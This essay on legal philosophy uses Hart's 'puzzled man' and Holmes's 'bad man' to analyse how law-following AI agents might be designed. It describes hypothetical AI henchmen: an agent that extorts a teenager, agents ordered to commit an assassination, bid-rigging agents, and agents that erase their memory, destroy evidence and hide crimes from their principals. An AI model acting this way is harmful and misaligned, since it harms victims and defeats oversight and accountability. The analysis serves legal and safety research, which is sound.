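# Hart's Puzzled Citizen as a Model for Law-Following AI Agents

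## The bad man, the puzzled man and the law-following AI agent

The puzzled man is a figure in legal philosophy who will do what the law requires once he learns what that is. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced him in a single sentence of *The Concept of Law* (1961), also calling him the "ignorant man". Hart wanted a counterweight to the "bad man", an older and more famous figure introduced by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. The bad man cares about the law only because it lets him predict what will happen to him.

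For decades the bad man and the puzzled man belonged to an argument about the nature of law. They now have a practical use because companies build AI agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions such as sending messages, buying things or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Their builders have to decide how an agent will behave when a legal prohibition stands in the way of its goal. Some legal scholars want agents that obey the law even when the people they serve would gain from breaking it, and have used the bad man as a model of the agent to avoid. The puzzled man is a natural model for the agent to build, though almost nobody writing about AI has mentioned him.

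### Holmes's bad man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes asked why people pay lawyers. He was then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts. According to When and Where in Boston's *Holmes, Oliver Wendell Jr. “The Path of the Law”*, he was speaking at the dedication of a new home for the Boston University School of Law. He answered that judges command the force of the state, and people pay lawyers to find out when they are in danger of running into it. Lawyers therefore study how to predict what courts will do. For example, a lawyer retelling a client's story leaves out the white hat the client wore when he made a contract, because the courts will act the same way whatever he had on his head.

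Holmes therefore treated a statement of legal duty as a prediction that a court will make a man suffer if he does, or fails to do, certain things. He applied this idea to contracts, where the duty to keep one's word meant that one must pay damages for breaking it, "and nothing else".

Holmes used the bad man to keep such forecasts apart from moral judgments. He thought lawyers constantly confused the two because the law takes so much of its vocabulary from morals, including rights, duties, malice, intent and negligence. His remedy was to look at the law from the point of view of a bad man, who wants to know it only so that he can foresee the "material consequences" of what he does. A good man finds reasons in his conscience, inside the law or outside it, so his view is a poor guide to where the law ends. The bad man shares none of his neighbours' scruples, but he wants to keep his money and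 stay out of jail, so he has every reason to learn exactly where the courts will step in. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not what follows from ethical principles, and Holmes said he largely agreed.

Holmes was not recommending the bad man as a character; his only purpose was to help his listeners learn and understand the law. He asked them not to take him for a cynic, called the law a deposit of the moral life of the race, and said that practising it tends to make good citizens. In *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, the legal philosopher David Luban (1997) partly defends Holmes. He ties the address to Holmes's ideas about law practice and warns against reading later schools of jurisprudence back into it, but he also thinks that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions. Later writers often treat the bad man as a type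 of person, or lately of machine, but in the address he is closer to a viewpoint that a law student adopts temporarily.

### Kelsen's recasting and Hart's reply

Hart comes to the bad man in the third chapter of *The Concept of Law*, *The Variety of Laws*, which tests a simple model on which every law is an order backed by a threat. Criminal statutes fit the model fairly well, but rules about how to make a will, a contract or a marriage do not, since nobody orders anyone to make a will. One way to rescue the model is to treat such rules as fragments of the laws that do involve a threat, rather than as complete laws.

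The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen took this manoeuvre to its limit. On his view, as Hart reports it, there is strictly no law against murder, only a law directing officials to apply sanctions, meaning penalties or other legal harms, to people who commit murder. Every genuine law has the same form: if such-and-such happens, officials are to impose such-and-such a sanction. Whatever else we think of as law becomes part of the if-clause. For example, the Wills Act, an English statute of 1837, requires two witnesses for a will. In Kelsen's form, this requirement becomes one condition in a direction to courts: if a will with these provisions exists, two witnesses attested it, and the executor refuses to pay the legacies, then the court is to apply sanctions to the executor. Constitutional rules are treated the same way, so Parliament's power to make law becomes a condition that recurs in a vast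 number of instructions to judges.

Hart also described a milder version, which still treats the criminal law as orders to citizens backed by threats and recasts only the rules that give people legal powers. He called the theory formidable and examined it carefully. He noticed, for example, that the extreme version departs from the original model, in which a ruler threatens the public. In Kelsen's version, a legal system instructs its own officials, who may face no penalty if they ignore the instruction.

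Kelsen treats a law as an instruction to officials, such as an instruction to a judge to fine people for dropping litter, while Holmes treats it as a prediction of what courts will do. Someone who knows the local court may accept that the judge is instructed to impose the fine but doubt that he will. Both theories, however, centre on the court's reaction and treat the citizen's conduct as what triggers it. Defenders of recasting laws in Kelsen's form could therefore appeal to Holmes's bad man. They said this form makes the law clearer because it shows the bad man everything he wants to know.

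Hart accepted that this might be true but thought it an inadequate defence. He asked why the law should not be at least as concerned with the puzzled man, who will do his legal duty "if only he can be told what it is". He asked the same about a man who wants to arrange his affairs and needs someone to explain how. In this passage Hart tells no story about the puzzled man and doesn't say how many such people there are, and the example gets its force from the argument around it.

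Part of that argument concerns how criminal law works when it succeeds. A policeman on traffic duty gives an order to one motorist, face to face, whereas a statute sets a general standard. Members of the public have to find out about it, see that it covers them and adjust what they do, all without an official present. In Hart's phrase, they apply the rules "themselves to themselves". He accepted that sanctions matter, since they supply a motive for conforming. But the rules that direct courts to punish come into play only after somebody has broken the law, when the main purpose of the system has already failed in that instance. A theory that treats those rules as the whole of the law describes how the system responds to failure and leaves out how it normally works.

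Holmes himself asked what difference it makes to the bad man whether the state fines him or taxes him a certain sum for doing something, and he thought it made very little. He could find only two further disadvantages that the law attaches to a wrong but not to a taxed or licensed act. A contract to do a prohibited thing is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages cannot recover a share from his accomplices. Holmes considered both rules rather insignificant and thought they could be abolished without much disturbance.

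Hart answers that a fine involves an offence and a tax does not. A person who is fined has broken a rule meant to guide him, while a taxpayer has done nothing wrong, even when officials collect the same sum from both. Hart admitted that the line can blur. Governments sometimes tax an activity to discourage it, and inflation can shrink a fine until people pay it cheerfully, offences multiply and the fine feels like a mere tax. He took the second case as evidence for his view, because it happens when people lose the sense that the rule is a standard they should take seriously.

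I am not sure it helps him as much as he thought.

 

A follower of Holmes can reply that behaviour changed when the penalty fell, so the penalty had been the main reason many people complied. Even so, the point about information stands. Suppose we have only a direction in Kelsen's form: if anyone does X, officials are to take fifty pounds from him. The bad man can plan around that, but the puzzled man can't tell from it whether he ought to refrain from X or may do X and pay. Recasting the law as a direction to officials removes its answer to his question.

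Hart's last illustration is a theorist who claims that all the rules of cricket are really instructions to officials. On this view, the rule about what counts as a run directs the scorer to record it, and the rule about being caught directs the umpire to send a man off the field. This may accurately describe what scorers and umpires do, but it fails as an account of the game because it hides how players use the rules to decide what to do. A defender of Kelsen might reply that players could work out their own rules from the instructions to officials. Often they could, but not always, because the same instruction can be compatible with two different messages to the public, as the fine and the tax show.

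Hart made a parallel objection to the milder version of the theory, on behalf of the man who wants to arrange his affairs. The power to make contracts and wills turns a citizen, who would otherwise only bear duties, into what Hart called "a private legislator". Treating this power as just one of the conditions for punishing somebody obscures why people value it. These objections defeat the bad man's claim to be the only person whose questions the law exists to answer, though he may be perfectly right about his own interests. Later in the book, Hart separately attacks the idea that law is a prediction of what courts will decide.

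### The law-following agent and the AI henchman

Holmes entered the debate about AI agents mainly through *Law-Following AI* (2025), a *Fordham Law Review* article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter. They defined an "AI agent" as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. They said that no such system existed yet, and accepted that lawmakers would probably want a less demanding definition. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) defines agents more loosely, as systems that pursue complex goals in complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly on the world. The looser definition is better here, since an agent can break the law without matching an expert at everything.

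Lawyers and economists call the person or body an agent acts for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. For simplicity, they assume a single human principal, but they concede that real arrangements will often be more complicated. Loyalty alone does not determine what the agent does when its principal orders a crime, or when a crime nobody ordered would be the quickest way to do the job.

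O'Keefe and colleagues define a law-following AI as an agent designed to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They do not insist that it obey every law perfectly. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and they leave room for an agent that sometimes takes a legal risk. They think the case for such agents is strongest where AI exercises government power, and they are unsure when the law should require them elsewhere.

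The opposite design, the AI henchman, is just as loyal but treats the law only as a source of trouble for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who scrupulously obeys traffic laws because a speeding stop could lose him the cargo. If courts hold principals liable for what their agents do, a henchman has reason to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace, but it will still commit those that are not. In one of the article's invented cases, set in 2028, criminals instruct an agent to find members of an online chat group who have recently made money on cryptocurrency. The agent picks a sixteen-year-old, identifies him from an old email address, and extorts 90 percent of his holdings by threatening to humiliate him before his family and classmates.

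O'Keefe and colleagues say that the henchman treats legal obligations much as the bad man does. It obeys only when it predicts that the downsides of a violation will outweigh the benefits. They credit the comparison to a conversation with the law professor Peter Salib and note that two earlier articles, one from 2019, make similar arguments.

The comparison between the bad man and the henchman is good but not exact, for reasons found in the article itself. The bad man fears for his own money and liberty, while the henchman has nothing of its own to lose and considers only the risks to its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues emphasize this difference when they discuss government. Human officials who break the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, and a state that replaced them with henchmen would lose that check. They describe such a state as staffed by "Holmesian bad men loyal only to their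 principals". In a footnote they also report Luban's distinction between Holmes's bad man, who at least pays what he owes, and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and then obstructs the attempt to collect. On that reading, they say, the henchman is closer to the very bad man.

They turn to Hart for a better model and take from him the "internal point of view", the attitude of people who accept a rule as a standard for conduct. They leave open whether a machine can really have such an attitude and argue that designers can build one that acts as though it had one. They do not mention the puzzled man there.

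### The puzzled man in writing about AI

Later work on law and AI also cites Holmes and Hart, though for other purposes. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites Holmes's address and argues that AI agents, as a new class of legal actors, could pose new challenges to theories of law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt wrote with Nicholas Caputo and others, cites Hart for the point that the law is often silent on important moral questions, and raises the question of what would help AI systems obey the spirit of the law as well as its letter. The Lawfare workshop proceedings describe predicting judgments as a crucial task for a law-following agent but "not the whole picture", with a citation to an encyclopaedia-style entry on the bad man.

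*Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) seems to be the only text on AI that names the puzzled man. The paper is about software that forecasts court decisions, which are the bad man's main concern. Its section on Holmes quotes Hart's question about the puzzled man in full, as an aside, and the next sentence puts the matter outside the paper's scope. Nobody appears to have developed the puzzled man as a model for an AI agent.

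Someone can hold the internal point of view, which is an attitude towards rules, while knowing perfectly well what the rules are. The puzzled man is willing to follow the rules but doesn't know what they require, and agents at work are often in that position. Kolt describes a startup whose founder leaves the early work to a team of AI agents. One scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for ideas, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors. The scraping may have breached the websites' terms of service, the resulting prototype may have infringed a patent, and the forecasts may have been fraudulent. Neither fear of a penalty nor a sincere wish to obey would tell the agents whether any of this was unlawful. The same agents may need to buy data under a contract or negotiate a licence, and then they resemble Hart's other figure, the man who wishes to arrange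 his affairs. Kolt calls agents "subjects" and "consumers" of law, and he bases this on the startup example, without using Hart's figures.

Whether the puzzled man fits an AI agent is less obvious than the startup makes it look. Hart's man is already willing to follow the law, and he acts on his own behalf. An AI agent has whatever dispositions its developers managed to give it, and it works for a principal who may prefer a henchman. Hart's description also includes the condition "if only he can be told", which presupposes that the law has an answer a willing agent can act on and that somebody is in a position to give it. This leaves open what must be in place before an AI agent can count on these conditions, and what it should do when it cannot.

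## How each figure decides: penalty, permission and validity

Suppose for now that the law is clear and everyone knows it. The bad man and the puzzled man then have the same information, but they use it at different points in a decision and can reach opposite results. Writing each one as a procedure, with inputs, a calculation and an output, makes it easier to see what a developer would have to build to get one rather than the other. The formulas are a reconstruction, since neither Holmes nor Hart wrote any.

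### The sum and the filter

The bad man estimates how much more he would gain by breaking a rule than by taking his best option within it (g). He also estimates the probability that he will suffer a penalty (p) and the size of that penalty (s), counting fines, damages and anything else that would hurt him. He breaks the rule when g > p × s. The prohibition matters to him only for working out p and s, so if the penalty disappeared while the prohibition stayed in force, he would ignore the prohibition.

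The puzzled man lists what he could do, strikes out whatever the law forbids, and picks the remaining option that best serves his purposes. In choosing among the lawful options, he can be as ambitious and self-interested as the bad man, because Hart requires only that he be willing to do what the law demands. The order of the steps matters, because a man who compared the gains first, and consulted the law only when two options came out close, would be a bad man with a slight preference for obeying the law.

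Suppose an agent buys steel for a manufacturer at sealed-bid auctions, and a rival's agent wants the same lots. If the two agents share their bids in advance, they can avoid outbidding each other, and the manufacturer saves 200,000 dollars compared with honest bidding. Suppose also that sharing bids is illegal, the fine is 2 million dollars, and the authorities catch 5 percent of offenders. The expected fine is 0.05 × 2,000,000, or 100,000 dollars. That is half the gain, so the bad man shares his bids. On average he comes out 100,000 dollars ahead, although one time in twenty he ends up 1.8 million dollars worse off.

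At a detection rate of 10 percent, the expected fine is 200,000 dollars, which equals the saving from sharing, so the bad man is indifferent. At higher rates he bids honestly, and an observer could not tell him from a puzzled man. If the principal is immune from the fine, p × s is zero and the bad man shares even to save 200 dollars.

None of these changes affects the puzzled man, who rules out bid-sharing before he looks at any of the numbers. He responds to changes in what the law prohibits. If the legislature narrowed the prohibition so that it no longer covered this auction, he would consider bid-sharing again. If it kept the prohibition but abolished the fine, he would go on bidding honestly, while the bad man would start sharing bids.

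### Making an act valid

Many of the rules the purchasing agent meets set conditions for a valid legal act rather than prohibiting conduct. When it wins an auction and has to conclude a contract with the seller, it resembles Hart's "man who wishes to arrange his affairs". This man starts from a legal result he wants, such as an enforceable contract or a valid will, and works back to the steps that would produce it. *The Variety of Laws* sorts the conditions he has to check. Some concern who may act, for instance only adults of sound mind. Others concern form, such as writing, signature or witnesses, and others limit what people can create, as when public policy rules out certain contracts. He ends with a list of steps, or he finds that no steps would produce the result.

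If a person making a will misses a required step, the result is a nullity, an act without legal effect, but he has not committed an offence. Some jurists nevertheless tried to fit such cases into the model of orders backed by threats by treating nullity as a kind of penalty. On their account, a person making a will finds two witnesses for the same reason that a would-be thief decides not to steal, which is to avoid a bad consequence.

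Hart gave several reasons for not treating nullity as a penalty. Nullity need not be bad for the person affected, since a man sued on a contract he never properly signed may be delighted to learn that it does not bind him. Criminal penalties are also meant to discourage the conduct they punish, but nullity is not meant to stop people making each other informal promises, only to leave those promises unenforceable. Hart compared the opposing view to thinking that a game's scoring rules are designed to eliminate every move except kicking goals.

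Hart's best argument for distinguishing punishment from nullity compares what remains of a rule when each is removed. Without punishment, the law against assault would still set an intelligible standard, that people should not assault each other. Without nullity, nothing would remain of the rule that a will needs two witnesses, because a will with one witness would be as good as a will with two. Nullity is therefore part of the rule about wills, while punishment is an addition to the law against assault.

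A legal act can be defective and still bind people until a court sets it aside. In Hart's day, English county courts could try claims to land only up to an annual value of one hundred pounds. A judge who exceeded the limit committed no offence, and his order bound the parties until a higher court quashed it. An agent arranging its principal's affairs therefore has to know whether an act is valid, void, or valid until a court sets it aside.

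For an AI agent, the first question of validity is whether software can make a contract without human review. In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows the "electronic agents" of two parties to form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, so the agent can still fail because of a missing formality or a term that the courts will not enforce.

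An agent modelled on the bad man would handle most of this well, since it too wants the seller to be bound. The two models could diverge when an invalid contract would suit the principal. A henchman might leave a formality undone so that its principal could walk away if the price of steel fell. The puzzled man would first want to know whether the law allows this. If it does, he may do the same, because he rules out only unlawful conduct, and a good deal of sharp practice is lawful.

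Lawmakers can also use nullity as a deterrent. O'Keefe and colleagues mention nullification rules among the ways to encourage the use of law-following agents. Suppose such a rule voided contracts made by agents without the required safeguards. Hart's subtraction test would then give a different result, because removing the nullity would still leave an intelligible standard that people should not do business through agents lacking these safeguards. The nullity would work as a sanction, and a bad man would weigh it like any other.

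### A price in the objective or a limit on the options

Engineers face a version of the same choice, which Lemley and Casey (2019) explain with a red light in *Remedies for Robots*. A programmer can write an if-then rule that works like an injunction and stops the robot from ever entering the intersection while the light is red. Alternatively, the programmer can attach a negative weight to entering, which works like damages, and the robot will consider it along with the other advantages and disadvantages. An infinite weight, they say, is in practice a ban. If the weight reflects a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash, the robot will cross whenever the benefit of crossing is greater.

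Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a more general form of this distinction. The standard mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and affects which state comes next. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Write R for the total reward a policy earns on average, and C for the average number of violations it commits. A developer who uses a penalty looks for the policy that gives the largest value of

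R − λ × C

where λ (lambda) is the price of one violation. In a constrained Markov decision process, the developer looks instead for the policy with the largest R among those that satisfy

C ≤ d

where d is the number of violations that the developer will tolerate. The first expression is the bad man's sum, with λ in the place of p × s. The second resembles the puzzled man's filter, but only when d is zero. A count of violations cannot fall below zero, so an average of zero means that the policy never breaks the rule. If d is 0.05, the agent may break it once in twenty runs, and a well-optimised agent will save those violations for the occasions when they pay best. That is a quota, and no one would describe a man with an annual quota of frauds as willing to do what the law requires.

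The two forms are closely related, because a common way to train an agent under a constraint is to penalize violations and keep adjusting the penalty, λ. The training procedure raises λ while the agent commits more violations than d allows, and lowers it when violations fall below that limit. λ therefore depends on how large a penalty it takes to stop the violations, whereas the bad man's expected fine depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught. In the steel auction, any λ above 200,000 dollars is enough to keep the agent bidding honestly. If a later auction offered a saving of 5 million dollars, λ would have to exceed 5 million, but the bad man's expected fine would still be 100,000.

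A finite penalty works like a prohibition only when the temptation is smaller than the penalty. An agent trained on modest temptations could behave for a long time as if it had a filter, then give way to a much larger temptation. Today's agents are mostly language models, which developers shape with examples, rewards and written instructions, and one cannot usually open such a system and find λ. The distinction between a penalty and a filter still helps evaluators decide what to test. To learn which figure an agent resembles, an evaluator should vary the gain from breaking the law and the chance of detection, and see whether the agent's conduct changes.

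### The case for machines that count the cost

Several legal scholars have argued that the bad man is the right model for machines, or at least the one we should expect. In *Amoral Machines*, Casey (2017) argued that philosophers and engineers debating whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash had overlooked the legal system. Firms pay damages according to legal rules, so a firm that maximises profit will design cars that minimise its liability.

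In Casey's example, five teenagers run into the road after a ball. The car can hit them, or it can swerve, overturn and injure its single passenger. Under strict liability the firm pays for all injuries, whoever was at fault. Injuring one person costs less than injuring five, so the car swerves. If contributory negligence is a defence, the firm owes nothing to victims whose own carelessness helped to cause the accident. The teenagers were careless and the passenger was not, so the car hits the teenagers. Only the legal rule differs between the two situations, and Casey points out that they are morally indistinguishable. His remedy is for citizens to change the law until the cheapest behaviour is also the right behaviour.

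This account explains the incentives well, and it can hold even if everyone involved finds the result repugnant. It is less complete as an account of what the law requires. The defence of contributory negligence determines who pays after an accident, but it does not permit drivers to run over careless teenagers, and a puzzled man who read it would still want to know what care he owed them. Casey also cites Tesla, whose driver-assistance system kept close to the posted speed limit. He treats this as profit prevailing over ethics, since the engineers followed the law instead of working out a moral speed for each road. But the puzzled man would also look up the limit and keep to it, so the example fits both models.

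In their joint article, Lemley and Casey add an engineering argument. People know that "don't run a red light" has an unspoken exception for the driver who has to escape an oncoming truck. A programmer who writes the rule as an absolute ban has to foresee and specify every exception. Systems that learn their own methods make this harder, because engineers cannot reliably predict how a ban will interact with everything else the system has learned. Lemley and Casey conclude that Holmes's bad man will finally exist, "though ironically, not as a man at all", because for most purposes robots will have to weigh actions against goals and risks, and the law will enter that calculation as a cost.

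The argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. O'Keefe and colleagues, replying to the older literature in general, say it assumed that computers could not interpret laws written in ordinary language, so someone would have to translate each law into code. Current systems can read a statute together with its exceptions. If a truck is bearing down on an agent, the agent can ask whether crossing on red would be unlawful in that situation, even if no programmer listed trucks in advance. Its filter can be as flexible as the law, though no better than its reading of the law. The choice between a rigid ban and a price came from the programming methods that Lemley and Casey had in mind, and an agent modelled on the puzzled man needs neither.

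Another advantage of the bad man is that the economic theory of deterrence suits machines better than it suits people. The economist Gary Becker argued that when offenders often escape, the penalty should rise until the probability of detection times the penalty equals the harm done. If bid-sharing costs other people $300,000 and the authorities catch one case in twenty, the fine should be $6 million. The expected fine is then $300,000, which exceeds the agent's gain, so the agent bids honestly.

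This policy looks unfair when applied to people, because a few unlucky offenders suffer enormously for what many others did. Lemley and Casey note that we are less likely to feel bad about treating robots harshly, and that robots can do the arithmetic far better than people. They also identify two difficulties. Someone has to estimate how many violations go undetected, and the penalty has to affect the robot's own calculation. Many robots pursue goals other than money, such as a successful operation or a low rate of reoffending among parolees, and no fine will deter a robot that is indifferent to money.

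They also show that remedies can lose force when the offender is a machine. Courts sometimes order wrongdoers to hand over their profits, and people seem to mind this more than the amount alone would explain, but a machine responds only to the amount. If the steel-buying agent's principal only had to return the 200,000 dollars when caught, a detection rate of 5 percent would make the expected loss 10,000 dollars, and the agent would still share bids. Such a remedy deters the agent only if the authorities catch it every time.

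Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, apply the economic theory to criminal law. They consider crimes that a machine commits when no human had the guilty state of mind the offence requires. Their example is an AI trader with the goal of maximising profit, which learns by itself that manipulating the market is an efficient way to do it. They contrast this with the 2010 "flash crash", which they attribute to Navinder Sarao's trading strategy. Investigators could trace that algorithm's conduct back to Sarao's intentions. With the AI trader, there may be no person with such intentions, and the machine lacks the moral capacities that would make it a proper object of blame.

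Most writers saw this as a gap in responsibility, and argued about whether to stretch the idea of guilt to fit machines or companies. Nerantzi and Sartor call it a gap in deterrence. They propose a separate punitive regime for what they call *machina economica*, an AI agent that chooses actions according to expected utility, a numerical measure of how well each outcome serves the agent's goal. Two familiar objections to treating human criminals as rational calculators are that people are often irrational, and that they have moral rights which forbid using them as instruments to deter others. Neither objection applies to a machine that is built to optimise and has no moral rights. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that developers might also build agents whose overriding goal is to comply with norms, which they call *machinae legales*, but they still think it makes sense to treat certain potentially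 criminal agents as Holmesian bad men.

The proposal is sensible for an agent that already works this way. A trader that maximises expected profit will respond to an expected cost, and it would be strange not to use the only means of influencing it. Whether we should want more such agents is a separate question. Other scholars doubt that the law should aim penalties at machines at all. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch think that punishing AI could act as a deterrent and express society's condemnation, but that these benefits don't justify the drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would need. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, with perhaps wider civil liability.

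### An agent with nothing to lose

A henchman considers only the penalties its principal might face, and some principals face little risk of any. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent in an election. She may believe that the courts will treat her as immune from prosecution. Some judges' reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision would support that belief, though other lawyers reject that reading. The killing would be murder whether or not anyone could prosecute her, so an agent that filters out unlawful acts needs no further information to refuse. For a henchman, however, s is zero and the calculation favours obeying.

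Personal liability only partly restrains human officials. Immunity often protects them from civil suits, and governments commonly pay the damages that police officers owe. The threat of criminal prosecution is more serious, and it applies to each subordinate who has to carry out an illegal order. A court might order a henchman's principal to keep the agent within the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this would not change much. The henchman would still take any opportunity it found to benefit its principal without exposing the principal to punishment for contempt of court.

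Even the ordinary bad man may be too optimistic a model, since he pays what he owes, while Luban's "very bad man" also evades the penalty. The bad man takes p and s in the formula as given, but the very bad man tries to change them. If p and s both fall as he spends more on evasion, he breaks the rule when g > p × s + e for some amount e that he can afford to spend.

An AI henchman can start evading detection before the offence. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it might have a memory its operators can erase, destroy evidence, and conceal its crimes even from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. It would also probably not betray its principal for a lighter sentence, as a human accomplice might. Lemley and Casey point out that corporate conspiracies often come to light because so many people know about them, and that future robotics firms may need fewer people to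 commit and conceal the same wrong.

In the auction example, the ordinary bad man is indifferent to sharing when the detection rate is 10 percent. If the very bad man can cut the rate to 2 percent by spending 20,000 dollars on concealment, his expected fine is 40,000 dollars and his total cost is 60,000, so he shares. Doubling the fine to 4 million dollars would stop the ordinary bad man, whose expected fine would rise to 400,000. The very bad man's total cost would rise only to 100,000, so he would still share. Higher fines also make concealment more worthwhile, as Lemley and Casey acknowledge in a footnote. Becker's formula needs a reliable estimate of how often offenders escape, but these offenders are working to change that rate.

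Supporters of deterrence can reply that the penalty need not fall on the principal. If a developer builds the sanction into the agent's own utility function, the agent has something to lose even when its principal is immune. *AI Crime*, a current project at the Max Planck Institute, proposes such a mechanism, an "AI deterrence formula" inside the agent, and would reserve punishment for human principals who fail to install one or who delegate carelessly. This is a real answer to O'Keefe and colleagues, but it gives up part of the bad man's appeal. People mostly care about money and freedom already, so a legal system can deter them without first changing what they want. A penalty can deter a machine only if somebody has built the machine to respond to it. That is presumably why *Liability for Robots*, a paper on accident law, starts from the premise that robots are insensitive to threats of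 legal liability.

Once the agent applies the sanction to itself, there is also little reason to copy the courts' detection rate, because nobody else has to detect the violation. A developer could have the agent charge itself the full 2 million dollars every time. It would then refuse to share bids for a saving of 200,000, but would still do so for a saving of 3 million. A high enough internal charge becomes hard to distinguish from a filter. To charge itself for breaking the law, the agent also has to recognise, before it acts, that the act would be illegal, so it needs the same information from legal rules as the puzzled man.

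## Where the willingness to comply comes from

The puzzled man is already willing to obey the law when Hart introduces him, and Hart never explains why in *The Variety of Laws*. A developer who wants an agent like the puzzled man has to instill that willingness, since AI agents may well not follow the law by default, according to O'Keefe and colleagues.

### Inside and outside a rule

Hart came closest to an explanation two chapters later, in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. There he contrasted the internal point of view with the external point of view of a person who does not accept a group's rules but may know them well.

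Hart uses the example of a traffic light. Someone who has watched a busy street can say that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. He treats the light as a natural sign, the way clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers treat it as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. The observer may predict behavior well enough to live in the town without getting into trouble, but his description leaves out the drivers' belief that they ought to stop.

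Some members of the group think much as the observer does. They reject the rules and attend to them only because breaking them may have unpleasant consequences. Hart noticed that such people need the expressions "I was obliged to do it" and "You will probably suffer for it", but not "I had an obligation". A man who gave his money to a gunman was obliged to hand it over, though he had no obligation to. A man who owes military service still has an obligation to report, even if he has bribed the police and there is no chance of anyone punishing him. That last sentence is plainly consistent, so a statement of duty can't be only a forecast of punishment.

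In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro explains that taking the internal point of view means accepting the law's rules. Many scholars misread "internal" as the insider's view, the way the law looks to those who live under it. But the bad man also lives under the law and has to decide how to respond to it, yet he does not accept it. Shapiro therefore separates the practical question of whether someone accepts the rules from the theoretical work of describing them, which an outsider can do without taking a side.

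A language model learns largely by predicting text, including a great deal of text about the law. This training could give it a detailed understanding of what people count as lawful without making it inclined to act lawfully, just as an anthropologist can master a village's rules without adopting them.

### Acceptance without approval

On Shapiro's reading, someone who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises others who break it, does not object when other people make the same criticism, and expresses that criticism in words such as "ought" and "wrong". His example is the rule that men take off their hats in church. A man who accepts it takes off his own hat, thinks badly of a neighbour who keeps his on, and may say that he himself was wrong to forget last Sunday.

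The puzzled citizen need not think a rule morally good to be willing to follow it. In chapter nine of *The Concept of Law*, Hart said that people who accept a legal system voluntarily may do so out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, an unreflecting traditional attitude, or a wish to do as others do. He added that a person might even decide that he morally ought not to accept the system, yet continue to accept it. Shapiro adds the example of a judge who applies the law simply to collect his salary.

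Someone who accepts the law out of long-term self-interest still differs from the bad man, because he weighs his interests when he adopts the policy of complying, while the bad man weighs them each time he decides whether to comply. For example, a taxi driver might decide to keep to the speed limit because he expects that to benefit him over a long career. Late one night, on an empty road with no cameras, the bad man would recalculate and speed up. The taxi driver keeps to the limit without recalculating, because he has already settled the matter. Self-interest plays no part in his decision that night, but it may affect how long he keeps the policy, since he will have less reason to keep it when he is about to retire.

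In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the natural law philosopher John Finnis used Hart's own method to argue that Hart had stopped too early. Hart had argued that a theory of law should give a central place to people who accept the rules, since the bad man's view leaves so much out. Finnis replied that the people who accept the rules also differ among themselves. He treated those who go along from habit or self-interest as diluted cases, and gave the central place to people who regard legal obligation as at least presumptively a moral obligation. Such people have a reason to set up a legal system and to keep it going when it becomes inconvenient.

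Hart partly conceded Finnis's point. He wrote that a legal system is most stable when those who accept it feel morally bound to do so, and denied only that they must feel this way. That may be enough for a theory of law. Finnis's point matters more to someone choosing which motive to build into an agent, because the motives on Hart's list fail under different kinds of pressure. An agent that obeys because other agents obey would be a poor safeguard if most of them were henchmen. One that obeys because it believes the law is morally binding will keep obeying longer, but it may stop when it judges a particular law to be wicked. Whether that is a defect depends on how far one trusts its judgement.

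The puzzled man may not need to accept the rules in the full sense. In the sentence describing him, Hart mentions only a willingness to do what is required, not any criticism of others. Suppose a tourist asks a policeman whether people may drink beer in the park, is told they may not, and puts the bottle away. He has no opinion about whether the locals should have this rule and would not criticise others for breaking it. He fits Hart's description, although he meets only part of Shapiro's account of acceptance. Yet he does more than conform, since the bad man also conforms when the risk is high enough. The tourist needs a settled tendency to treat the answer as deciding what he does, even when no policeman is nearby.

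Hart also left open what "required" means. The philosopher Mark Greenberg notes in a footnote to *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016) that it is unclear whether the puzzled man wants to do what is legally required or what is morally required. The two readings differ when a law is unjust. The book Greenberg was reviewing takes the legal reading, and much of the argument about whether such people exist depends on that choice.

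### How many puzzled people there are

Frederick Schauer wrote that book, *The Force of Law* (2015), to restore coercion to the centre of legal theory. He agreed with Hart that there could be law without sanctions, but he doubted that many people obey the law just because it is the law, as he took the puzzled man to do.

Schauer's argument starts from the fact that most people who act lawfully do not do so because the law requires it. Hardly anyone refrains from cannibalism because a statute forbids it. Many people who are tempted to steal hold back for moral reasons, which they would have even if theft were legal. Schauer thought that theorists, Hart included, had missed this because they credited the law with all conduct that self-interest did not explain. To find puzzled people, he said, one has to look at cases where the law requires something that a person would otherwise think he should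 not do. According to Greenberg's summary, Schauer found few studies of such cases, but they suggested that many people then follow their own judgement, and that people overestimate how much the law affects their decisions. Schauer also cited non-compliance rates above fifty percent for various seldom-enforced rules, such as those on jury duty, pet licences, car-pool lanes and fares collected on trust.

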